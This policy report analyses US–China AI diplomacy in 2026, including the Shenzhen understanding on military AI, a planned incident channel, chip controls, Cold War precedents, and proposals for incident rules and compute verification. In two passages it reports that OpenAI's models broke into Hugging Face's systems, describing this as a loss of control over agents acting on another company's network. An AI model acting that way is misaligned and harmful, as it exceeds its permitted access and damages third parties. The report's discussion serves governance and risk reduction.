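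Trump was sending a different message in public. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match. Even if Bessent proposed a channel, the officials who had to build it might reasonably wonder how much the president wanted it.

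### Two accounts of Shenzhen

A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the September talks had been short of time, so negotiators left the specifics to November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"), lists what the two sides still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. It warns that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

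In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, would not say when the talks would resume and told a journalist to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by late October officials were discussing AI co-operation as a possible result of the next leaders' meeting.

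Bessent raised expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Exchanging test methods would go further than exchanging views, because each side would have to show the other something about how it works.

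Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC:

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Every use, down to a drone choosing a target |
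| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| No "major military operation" should be "launched without a human being involved" | The decision to start a major operation, but not what machines do once it is under way |

Under the first version, an army would break the agreement by using a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its operator. The third version would allow the army to use thousands of such drones, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

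The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, so they are weak evidence of a new agreement. Perhaps the leaders did discuss weapons and Beijing chose not to publicise it, or perhaps Bessent took a general remark by Xi as a specific commitment.

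Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The head of a finance ministry announced it in a television interview. Neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese armed forces are known to have issued a related order since, and without one the understanding depends on soldiers in both countries interpreting that interview the same way. Even the broadest version might require few changes, because American policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, and Chinese diplomats had argued for human control of weapons at the United Nations since at least 2021.

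### The November session and the incident channel

The November exchange was the only AI promise from Washington with a date attached. Whether the governments kept it depends on what they meant by the "next exchange". A September news agency report on Prokerala, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), took it to be the Shenzhen meeting. On that reading they kept the promise, since Xi and Trump talked about AI there.

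If they meant a working session of officials like the one in New York, there is no public sign that it happened. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or on the margins of the summit, but without a published result, outsiders would learn little about the definitions and reporting rules that negotiators put off in September.

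The incident channel is further behind. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still in development on 12 November. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel, and no use has been reported.

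The Moscow–Washington hotline was set up faster than the US–China AI channel. It came into service 71 days after the memorandum of June 1963, and by 5 December 2026, 71 days had passed since the White House announced the AI channel. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 1963 memorandum specified the equipment, and an AI channel also needs an agreed definition of an incident, but the governments had left that work for November.

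The definition matters in cases like one from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An American model had attacked a mainly American target, and it is unclear whether Washington would now have to tell Beijing about a similar incident. Beijing would have reason to want to know, because the next such model might attack a Chinese network. Tsinghua CISS warns that, amid deep mistrust, a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

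In the television interview after Shenzhen, Bessent complained that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. He may also have raised this with Chinese officials, but there was no public evidence that a working channel existed.

The leaders' next chance to add detail comes in mid-December, when Trump is due to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce have also been left for Miami, so trade may take up most of the time.

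### Chips and export lists

Both governments tightened their control of the technology during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers use by renting computing power in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

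A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to an AsiaOne report that month. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites and apps, and would exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

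Neither step broke a promise about AI, because the two sides had kept chips out of the New York talks and promised only to exchange views and warn each other. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, so the dialogue left out the AI question Beijing cared about most. The administration announced the new chip rules in the week of the summit, which shows how little the talks constrained American policy.

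Beijing's reaction to the new chip curbs is more encouraging. It cancelled military talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, but it went ahead with the November 2026 summit despite the curbs, most likely because it wanted the tariff truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test how long the good relations last. If relations break down, an AI dialogue held within the trade talks could easily fail too.

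Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models. A government with that view gains when its rival is delayed, so it has a reason to withhold the testing methods he had offered to share ten days earlier.

### Multilateral meetings

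Larger meetings have collected more signatures, all on non-binding texts. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. In Paris in February 2025 China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi both powers joined more than 80 states in calling for secure and trustworthy AI. On military AI, China supported a call to action at The Hague in 2023 but neither the American declaration of that year nor the text agreed in Seoul in 2024, and in February 2026 neither power endorsed the text from the next summit, in Spain. The UN has created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The clearest changes of conduct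 near these meetings were administrative. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models around the time of Bletchley, and many of the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 then published safety frameworks. The meetings may not have caused these changes, since Britain already had a task force working on the subject before it hosted the summit, and some of the leading companies had frameworks before Seoul. Neither the institutes nor the frameworks limited how states use AI in their own armed forces.

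### The record on the ladder

The table places each official step on the ladder of outcomes set out at the start, by what public evidence shows.

| Step | Legal status | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Non-binding agreement to talk | 1: officials met in Geneva six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | 1: attendance, with no second session |
| Lima, November 2024 | Non-binding; parallel summaries | 2: agreed words on nuclear decisions |
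| Beijing, May 2026 | Non-binding agreement to talk | 1: officials met in New York four months later |
| Washington, September 2026 | Non-binding; parallel texts | 2: agreed words on a dialogue and a channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Non-binding; spoken, and announced in detail by one side | 2, if Bessent's account is right |

No step has visibly reached the third rung, although the incident channel would do so once the two governments staffed it and agreed when to use it. Nothing has reached the fourth or fifth rung, where a state acts differently. The evidence is weaker for the armed forces than for the diplomats, because an order to keep a person in charge of a weapon would probably be secret. It is also early, since the Geneva dialogue had one session, the new dialogue has had one that both governments acknowledge, and the Shenzhen understanding is two weeks old.

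## Which features went with real change

Several older promises, unlike the US–China AI talks so far, coincided with state conduct on the top two rungs of the ladder of outcomes, which runs from attending a meeting (1) to giving up something the state wanted (5). Comparing them helps identify the conditions in which governments changed their behavior, but it cannot prove that any one condition caused the change.

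### The cases side by side

The table scores each case on nine features. "Interests" means the governments already wanted the result when they made the promise. "Visible" means the other side could see a breach for itself. A precise promise names a number, a date or a specific act. Reviews are regular meetings that examine what the parties have done, and an owner is an agency or organised public with a stake in keeping the promise. Pressure covers rewards and penalties from outside the forum. "Leaders" means heads of government backed the promise while officials carried it out, and "parity" means no party was much stronger than the others.

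The rung shown is the highest that states reached. A question mark means that causes other than the forum probably explain most of the change. Human rights appear twice because Soviet conduct changed sharply after 1986. The missile defence row covers the scientists' meetings, not the binding treaty of 1972.

| Case | Rung | Interests | Visible | Precise | Reviews | Owner | Pressure | Leaders | Parity | Legally binding |
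|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki human rights, to 1986 | 2 | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Helsinki human rights, from 1987 | 5 | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helsinki notification of exercises | 3 | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stockholm notification and inspection | 5 | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No |
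| Scientists' dialogue on missile defence | 4? | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | 3 | No | Yes | No | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No |
| Nuclear and missile export clubs | 5 | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 4 | Yes | No | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | No |
| Nuclear test moratoria | 5 | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No |
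| Nuclear Security Summits | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Biological returns | 3 | Part | No | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | No |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 4 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
| US–China encounter rules of 2014 | 3 | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Part | No |
| US–China cyber pledge of 2015 | 4? | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | No |
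| Lima statement on nuclear decisions | 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### Shared interests and leaders' backing

In all nine cases on the fourth and fifth rungs, the governments had at least a partial interest in the result and their leaders gave at least some support. Of the six cases on lower rungs, only the Lima statement had both, and the two governments could probably follow it without changing what they were already doing.

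Governments that already fully agree, as the American and Soviet navies did about avoiding collisions, will probably keep a promise, but they might have acted the same way without it. A forum can make a bigger difference when motives are mixed. Nuclear suppliers feared the spread of the bomb but also wanted to sell reactors, and most of them refused to sell to India for 16 years. The rules had little effect where one government wanted the opposite result, as China did when it used risky interceptions to discourage American surveillance.

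Desjardins (1996) argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that advocates had oversold these measures. She thought that people underrate the obstacles to a meaningful agreement, and that the measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security but achieve far less. The slow Stockholm talks fit this criticism, whereas the much larger withdrawals of 1991 took only days to announce.

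Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, sorted the conditions behind Europe's confidence-building measures into three groups: the setting (two roughly equal blocs, strong states, common institutions), the way governments negotiated, and political events. She judged that the setting and the negotiating method were not enough to start the process or move it forward. Each advance followed a political event, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which preceded the hotline. Fisher noted that nobody had clearly established whether the measures improved East–West relations or merely accompanied the improvement.

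The Soviet cases come closest to a controlled comparison. Before and after 1986, Moscow faced largely the same governments in the same forum, under the same human rights text, but with Gorbachev in charge it released prisoners and admitted inspectors. Gorbachev brought new interests as well as support from the top. According to AFSA, he believed he had to end the Cold War to achieve his ambitions for the Soviet Union. From these cases, we therefore cannot separate the effect of a leader's backing from the effect of the interests behind it.

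Support from leaders was not enough to change behavior where states' interests conflicted. Obama and Xi personally announced the 2014 memoranda on military encounters, but risky interceptions later increased.

Evaluators of unofficial dialogue also stress political will. In four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, Cuhadar found only one occasion when unofficial ideas affected the outcome of negotiations. On that occasion, the organisers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Jones (2026) concludes in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* that such talks rarely lead directly to an official agreement, though they can open contacts and give the parties space to consider new ideas.

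The amount of talk seems to matter less. Kaye, writing for RAND, estimated that about 750 people, some 200 of them military, took part in about 100 unofficial events on Middle Eastern security in the 1990s. Many learned the vocabulary of arms control, but the region's security policies did not change much. Some participants came away with a worse opinion of the other side. Kaye added that unofficial channels are often hardest to arrange when governments most need them.

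Organisers have beliefs about what helps ideas reach governments, but Çuhadar and Dayton, who catalogued 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004, found that nobody had yet validated those beliefs. The specialists they studied also did little planning for passing on their ideas.

### Visible conduct and precise promises

Visibility did not bring restraint by itself. American crews filmed the Chinese interceptions, and anyone with satellite pictures could watch China build its islands. The Soviet Union meant its 1981 exercises and troop movements near Poland to be seen, and Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002), in *Success or Failure?*, judge that the voluntary Helsinki measures had almost no effect on them. By contrast, the superpowers withdrew thousands of short-range warheads in 1991 although neither could verify the other's withdrawals.

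McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, gives visibility more weight. McDonnell compared three early American attempts to co-operate with Moscow on nuclear risks:

- In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side would let the other fly over its territory. Moscow rejected the plan within two weeks.
- The non-binding test moratorium of 1958–61 held for almost three years and then collapsed.
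- Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments reached an understanding on how far the United States could share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. It preserved the existing balance in Europe and opened the way to the binding NPT.

Co-operation was more likely to start and last when neither side expected the other to gain more from it, when policymakers took a long view, and when cheating was hard to hide. The first condition overlaps with shared interests, and the second fits the theory of repeated games.

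Open Skies would have made both countries far more visible, and it failed because Moscow saw the flights as an attempt to legitimise spying. McDonnell therefore advises inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become a way to gather intelligence. This is harder when the weapons are secret, since an inspector who can rule out cheating may also learn how the weapons work.

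Precise wording makes a breach easier to identify, but the Soviet army did little more than paperwork in response to the precise Helsinki rule on exercises. Lachowski and Rotfeld argue that only the stricter Stockholm criteria allowed governments to demand compliance, and they found no major breach of those criteria before the Cold War ended.

Even precise rules failed once armies were fighting. Russia did not announce its concentration of troops for the first Chechen war in 1994. During the Kosovo war in 1999, Russian inspectors complained that they could not enter areas in Albania and Macedonia where American forces were stationed. American commanders reportedly feared the Russians would pass information to Belgrade, but Britain and Germany let their commanders in Macedonia brief the same inspectors. Lachowski and Rotfeld call confidence a "fair-weather" feature that can hardly exist in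 a crisis.

### Reviews, owners and the South Asian record

Regular reviews went with failure almost as often as with success. The Soviet government attended the Helsinki follow-up meetings while it imprisoned the people who monitored its compliance, and no meeting checks whether the returns states submit on their biological activities are true. The test moratoria and the withdrawals of 1991 began without regular reviews. Reviews seem more useful for keeping a promise going than for starting one. The American and Soviet navies settled complaints at their review meetings for decades, but Washington and Moscow had no such meeting to settle doubts about Russia's short-range warheads.

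An owner helps most when it controls the conduct that the rules cover. The officers at the Incidents at Sea reviews came from the navies whose captains had to follow the rules. Chinese diplomats came to support the ASEAN Regional Forum, but they did not command the navy. The Soviet monitors cared a great deal about the human rights text, but the police could arrest them. Ownership also depends partly on self-interest, because agencies usually adopt rules that make their own work easier or safer.

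India and Pakistan, which are not in the table, provide a further check. According to CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia*, they have used the hotline between their heads of military operations, in place since 1971, most consistently, and the lines between prime ministers and between foreign secretaries unevenly. This supports the idea that a working agency is better than a leader at keeping a channel in use, though it does not make the channel reliable in a crisis. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk-Reduction Measures in Southern Asia* (1998) calls the two countries' record of carrying out their agreements "spotty, at best" and reports that their hotlines regularly went unused when tension rose.

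India and Pakistan now have numerous confidence-building measures but almost no trade or other engagement, and their military crises have become more frequent, according to *WMD in Asia-Pacific* (2022), published by APLN, a network of former officials and experts. Selection may explain part of this, but the record counts against the idea that governments can build trust just by accumulating such measures.

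Krepon's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* lists nine elements that Washington and Moscow put in place over three decades to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders on both sides gave these elements sustained attention, but the superpowers still went through several close calls and near-catastrophic accidents, so they are not a simple model for South Asia either.

### Pressure, parity and legal form

Outside pressure helped produce some of the changes that required governments to give up the most. American sanctions stopped Russia from giving India rocket technology, and the threat of sanctions probably reduced Chinese commercial hacking more than the 2015 pledge did. But the changes tended to last only as long as the pressure. Western criticism failed to stop Soviet arrests before 1987, and governments accepted the Stockholm inspections and the 1991 withdrawals without any threat of penalties.

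Experts disagree on whether to tie a promise to other issues. Fisher thinks the Helsinki process gained from its three baskets of subjects, because governments could trade progress on one for progress on another. McDonnell advises officials to keep possible areas of co-operation separate from other disputes. The cases support both views. The offer of a conference won concessions from Moscow on human rights, but Belarus suspended its uranium promise because of unrelated sanctions.

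Fisher lists rough parity among the European conditions, and Lachowski and Rotfeld stress that Europe had only two main blocs. Parity may matter for limits on rivals' forces, where the weaker side fears exposing itself. It seems unnecessary elsewhere. The United States was far stronger than most of the states that gave up uranium at the Nuclear Security Summits, and its money and influence helped persuade them. Fisher notes that states in South Asia and the Middle East adopted modest CBMs despite large imbalances.

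The table cannot show whether legal form matters, because only the Incidents at Sea Agreement is binding. India and Pakistan offer a better comparison, since they have kept one binding agreement and often broken another. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they exchange lists of those facilities every year. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, calls it the only instrument between them that both have carried out without fail, even in crises. In 1991 they also agreed to keep military aircraft out of each other's airspace, and each accuses the other of periodic violations. Exchanging a list takes one day a year and gives away little, whereas the airspace rule limits what pilots do every day. This difference in what the agreements demand explains the record better than legal form does, since both are binding.

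Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, examined 22 binding agreements between rivals since the First World War for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. Agreements between rival great powers tended to fail if they capped national forces or gave no outside body authority to carry them out. Lippert could not confirm the combinations expected to lead to success. These failures are a reason not to treat a binding text as a solution, although binding agreements may attempt harder things than non-binding ones.

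### Ranking the features

Results from small samples are fragile. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, scored 19 agreements for how much authority they gave to an outside body and for how well they worked. The two scores were only weakly related, and the authority score accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in success (r² = 0.12). Leaving out the failed Minsk accords on eastern Ukraine raises that figure to about 27 per cent.

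The definition of success matters as much. Lippert gave full marks to the 1920 treaty on Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago, because its parties never went to war over the islands, but they may never have wanted to. The number of cases also depends on who counts. Lippert counted about 40 such agreements since 1918 in *European Conventional Arms Control*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, and judged that they had succeeded more often than not.

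The table in this section is open to the same objections. Its cases are famous and well documented, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, and the table's 15 rows can cover at most 15 of them.

The pattern could also be due to chance. Three cases had no support from leaders, and all three are among the six on the lower rungs. If the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, that would happen about 4 per cent of the time, but changing one of those three scores from "no" to "part" raises the figure to 14 per cent. With eight unrelated features, the chance that at least one would fit the outcomes this well by luck is about 30 per cent.

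The ranking below therefore shows which features went with change, not how much difference each one made. The counts include cases scored "yes" or "part".

| Rank | Feature | Present in the nine higher cases | Present in the six lower cases | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interests at least partly aligned | 9 | 3 | Fully aligned governments might have acted anyway |
| 2 | Leaders' backing | 9 | 3 | Often arrives with new interests |
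| 3 | An owner | 8 | 2 | Agencies tend to adopt rules that suit them |
| 4 | Visible conduct | 8 | 4 | Governments also break promises in full view |
| 5 | Precise thresholds | 7 | 3 | States can stay just below the line |
| 6 | Outside pressure | 6 | 2 | The effect may end with the pressure |
| 7 | Rough parity | 7 | 3 | Strong states often persuade weak ones |
| 8 | Scheduled reviews | 6 | 5 | May prolong promises more than start them |
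| 9 | Binding legal form | 1 | 0 | One case |

The ranking does not follow the counts exactly. The gap between the two counts is no wider for visible conduct than for precise thresholds, but visible conduct ranks higher because McDonnell's cases and the theory of repeated games also support it. Outside pressure ranks above parity because the Russian rocket sale shows its effect fairly directly.

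## What the evidence implies for the US–China AI talks

American and Chinese officials have raised four subjects in their AI talks: warning each other of serious incidents, testing models before release, keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, and keeping humans involved in military decisions. Some outside experts want a fifth, limits on the pace or scale of AI development. The older cases suggest that talks on the first three could produce working procedures within a year, and perhaps small changes in conduct, but talks on the last two probably won't.

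The table scores each subject, as of early December 2026, on four features that accompanied real change in those cases. The last column is an estimate of the highest rung on the ladder of outcomes that the governments will reach by December 2027.

| Subject | Shared interest | Leaders' backing | An owner | Visible conduct | Likely rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Yes | Yes | No | Part | 3 |
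| Testing methods | Part | Part | Part | Part | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Keeping models from non-state attackers | Part | Part | Part | Part | 3 |
| Human involvement in military and nuclear decisions | Part | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Limits on pace or scale | No | No | No | Part | None |

The five subjects do not differ on the other features, since none has a precise threshold, scheduled reviews, a penalty or legal force. Negotiators could most easily add the threshold, and incident warnings are the obvious subject to try it on.

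### Warning of serious incidents

A government that hears nothing from its rival cannot tell whether there was no incident or the rival did not report one. It would notice an AI-run attack on its own ports, but probably not the theft of a foreign model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

Developers would have to change their conduct first, because they usually learn of an incident before officials do. A government office would then have to pass the warning on, and Washington has no obvious candidate. Asia Society lists nine American bodies that help govern advanced AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or risk talks with Beijing. China has a similar problem.

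Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, explain why existing lines are inadequate for AI incidents. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision off Hainan. But according to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, the defence link reportedly carried American reassurances in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. The AI talks will most likely produce a channel that works in tests but may go unanswered during a political dispute.

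### A worked incident rule

The table compares the channel announced in September with a rule that officials could write in a few pages. The rule is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

| Element | Channel announced in September | Worked rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "AI-related incidents", undefined | Always warn if a model gives real help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, if someone steals a leading model's weights, or if a developer loses control of a system acting on outside networks. Also warn of any other AI incident that crosses a border and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage |
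| Deadline | None | First notice within 24 hours of the responsible office learning of it; technical details within 72 hours |
| Contacts | None named | One civilian duty office in each capital, staffed day and night, which answers a monthly test message within two hours |
| Review | None | A private yearly meeting; a month beforehand, each side sends its list of late or missing notices |
| Drill | None | One planned and one unannounced exercise a year |

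*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes the automatic triggers, borrowing the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from a California law on advanced AI. Those figures alone would miss the most useful warnings. The law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief has had time to use the model.

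After the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the worked rule would have required Washington to notify Beijing within a day, because a developer had lost control of agents acting on another company's network. The casualty and damage figures alone would not have required a notice, and the September text lets each government decide for itself whether to give one.

The 24-hour deadline depends on domestic law, because each government would have to make its own companies report within hours. India gives organisations six hours to report cyber incidents to a national response team. California gives AI developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and their reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. If a developer used all 15 days, Beijing would hear on the sixteenth at the earliest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based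 World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 per cent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

A deadline for sending notices also makes silence informative. Suppose AI agents running on American servers disrupt a Chinese port, and Beijing initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the attack. Under a working rule, Washington might send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents and, as a ruse, after 20 per cent of attacks. A notice would then lower Beijing's estimate to about 10 per cent, and silence would raise it to 63 per cent. If the channel were vague and Washington used it after only 20 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks, silence would raise the estimate to just 34 per cent.

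A strict rule requiring governments to notify each other of accidents is dangerous if they staff it badly. If a company hides an accident, its government can't give notice, and the other government becomes more suspicious than it would have been without a rule. The two governments should run drills and set up company reporting before the promise takes effect.

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, without accusations or intelligence, which should make an embarrassing incident easier to report. They would also have civilian agencies run the channel. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum for shared definitions, routine exchanges, notification and reviews after incidents. Its model is the 1998 military maritime agreement. Beijing cancelled meetings under that agreement in 2022, so a civilian channel looks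 safer.

### Testing models before release

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants officials to start by discussing how to test AI models for extreme risks. Tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised. Chinese interest has grown since the failed Geneva talks of 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave, without sharing specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that draw out sensitive data.

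The United States could check much more than China could. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, so American testers can download one and check its published results. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models. In July 2026 Washington was still restricting Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, to approved American users. Beijing may well ask for access in return, which American politics would make very hard to grant.

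Secure hardware may eventually offer a way around this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. A tester could confirm that the model under test is the one in public use without being able to copy it. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

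For the US–China AI talks to have an effect, developers would have to change their behavior. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to a count by the consultancy Concordia cited in a Jewish World Review column. The nearest precedent is the nuclear laboratories' exchanges, which improved security at Chinese civilian institutes. Similar improvements seem possible among AI developers, but analysts would struggle to attribute them to the talks because China's internet regulator already runs security assessments before models go public.

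### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

A stolen model can be used to attack either country, so both governments want to prevent theft. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has already led to a Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Official progress has been slower. In May, Bessent expected talks on a protocol within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place after about 18 weeks.

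US and Chinese interests diverge over open-weight models. Once weights are published, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no one can recall them. Limits on open release would require the most change from Chinese companies, because that is how they spread their models at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that Beijing would treat American pressure for such limits as an attempt to hold back China's industry. Washington is also in a weak position to apply such pressure, because its own 2025 action plan praised open models.

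The Nuclear Security Summits offer a workable method, in which each government makes its own specific promise. Washington could promise a security standard for laboratories that hold dangerous models, and Beijing could promise that its developers will test whether models could help someone build weapons before publishing their weights. Outsiders could see whether a test report accompanied each release, but they could not easily see whether a laboratory was secure, and its owner might not know either. But governments are more likely to make promises about preventing theft than about open release.

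### Human control of weapons

A drone that picks its own target looks the same from the outside as one with a pilot, so neither government could check whether the other was keeping its promises about such weapons. The Pentagon and the Chinese armed forces would have to keep those promises, but they do not lead the talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States and China each had their own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and that in Lima they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Their promise to keep humans in control is therefore likely to hold. The closest precedent for other weapons is the 2014 memoranda on military encounters, which leaders announced in person and Chinese pilots later disregarded.

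The two militaries might achieve more with a narrower step, agreeing on the wording of emergency messages and practising sending them. In a scenario Ruhl imagines, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell their Chinese counterparts at once that they did not order its movements. Military lines could carry that message if both forces had prepared it in this way.

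### Limits on pace or scale, and how to check them

On 19 November President Trump told NBC that he and Xi Jinping thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Vice President Vance had earlier expressed the underlying worry when asked about a pause, saying he did not know whether China would pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes him as an example of why governments need evidence about each other's computing.

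Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of a limit on AI training, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for those above 10²². They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

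Other governments could see part of what such a limit would cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI has located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced the owners of 15.7 million.

Satellite detection is not enough to police the ban. An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, so a site with 1,000 of them, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under 12 days. Scher and colleagues propose moving chips into monitored buildings and banning groups of more than 16 H100s elsewhere. Sixteen would need about two years to reach the limit.

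Several researchers suggest approaching such a limit in stages:

- ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* would begin with a working group that shares inexpensive information.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Satellites could check the first of these but not the second.
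- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would use export controls as a trial. One method estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers trusted servers.
- Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres at once if governments let them in, though most of the technical tools need years of work.

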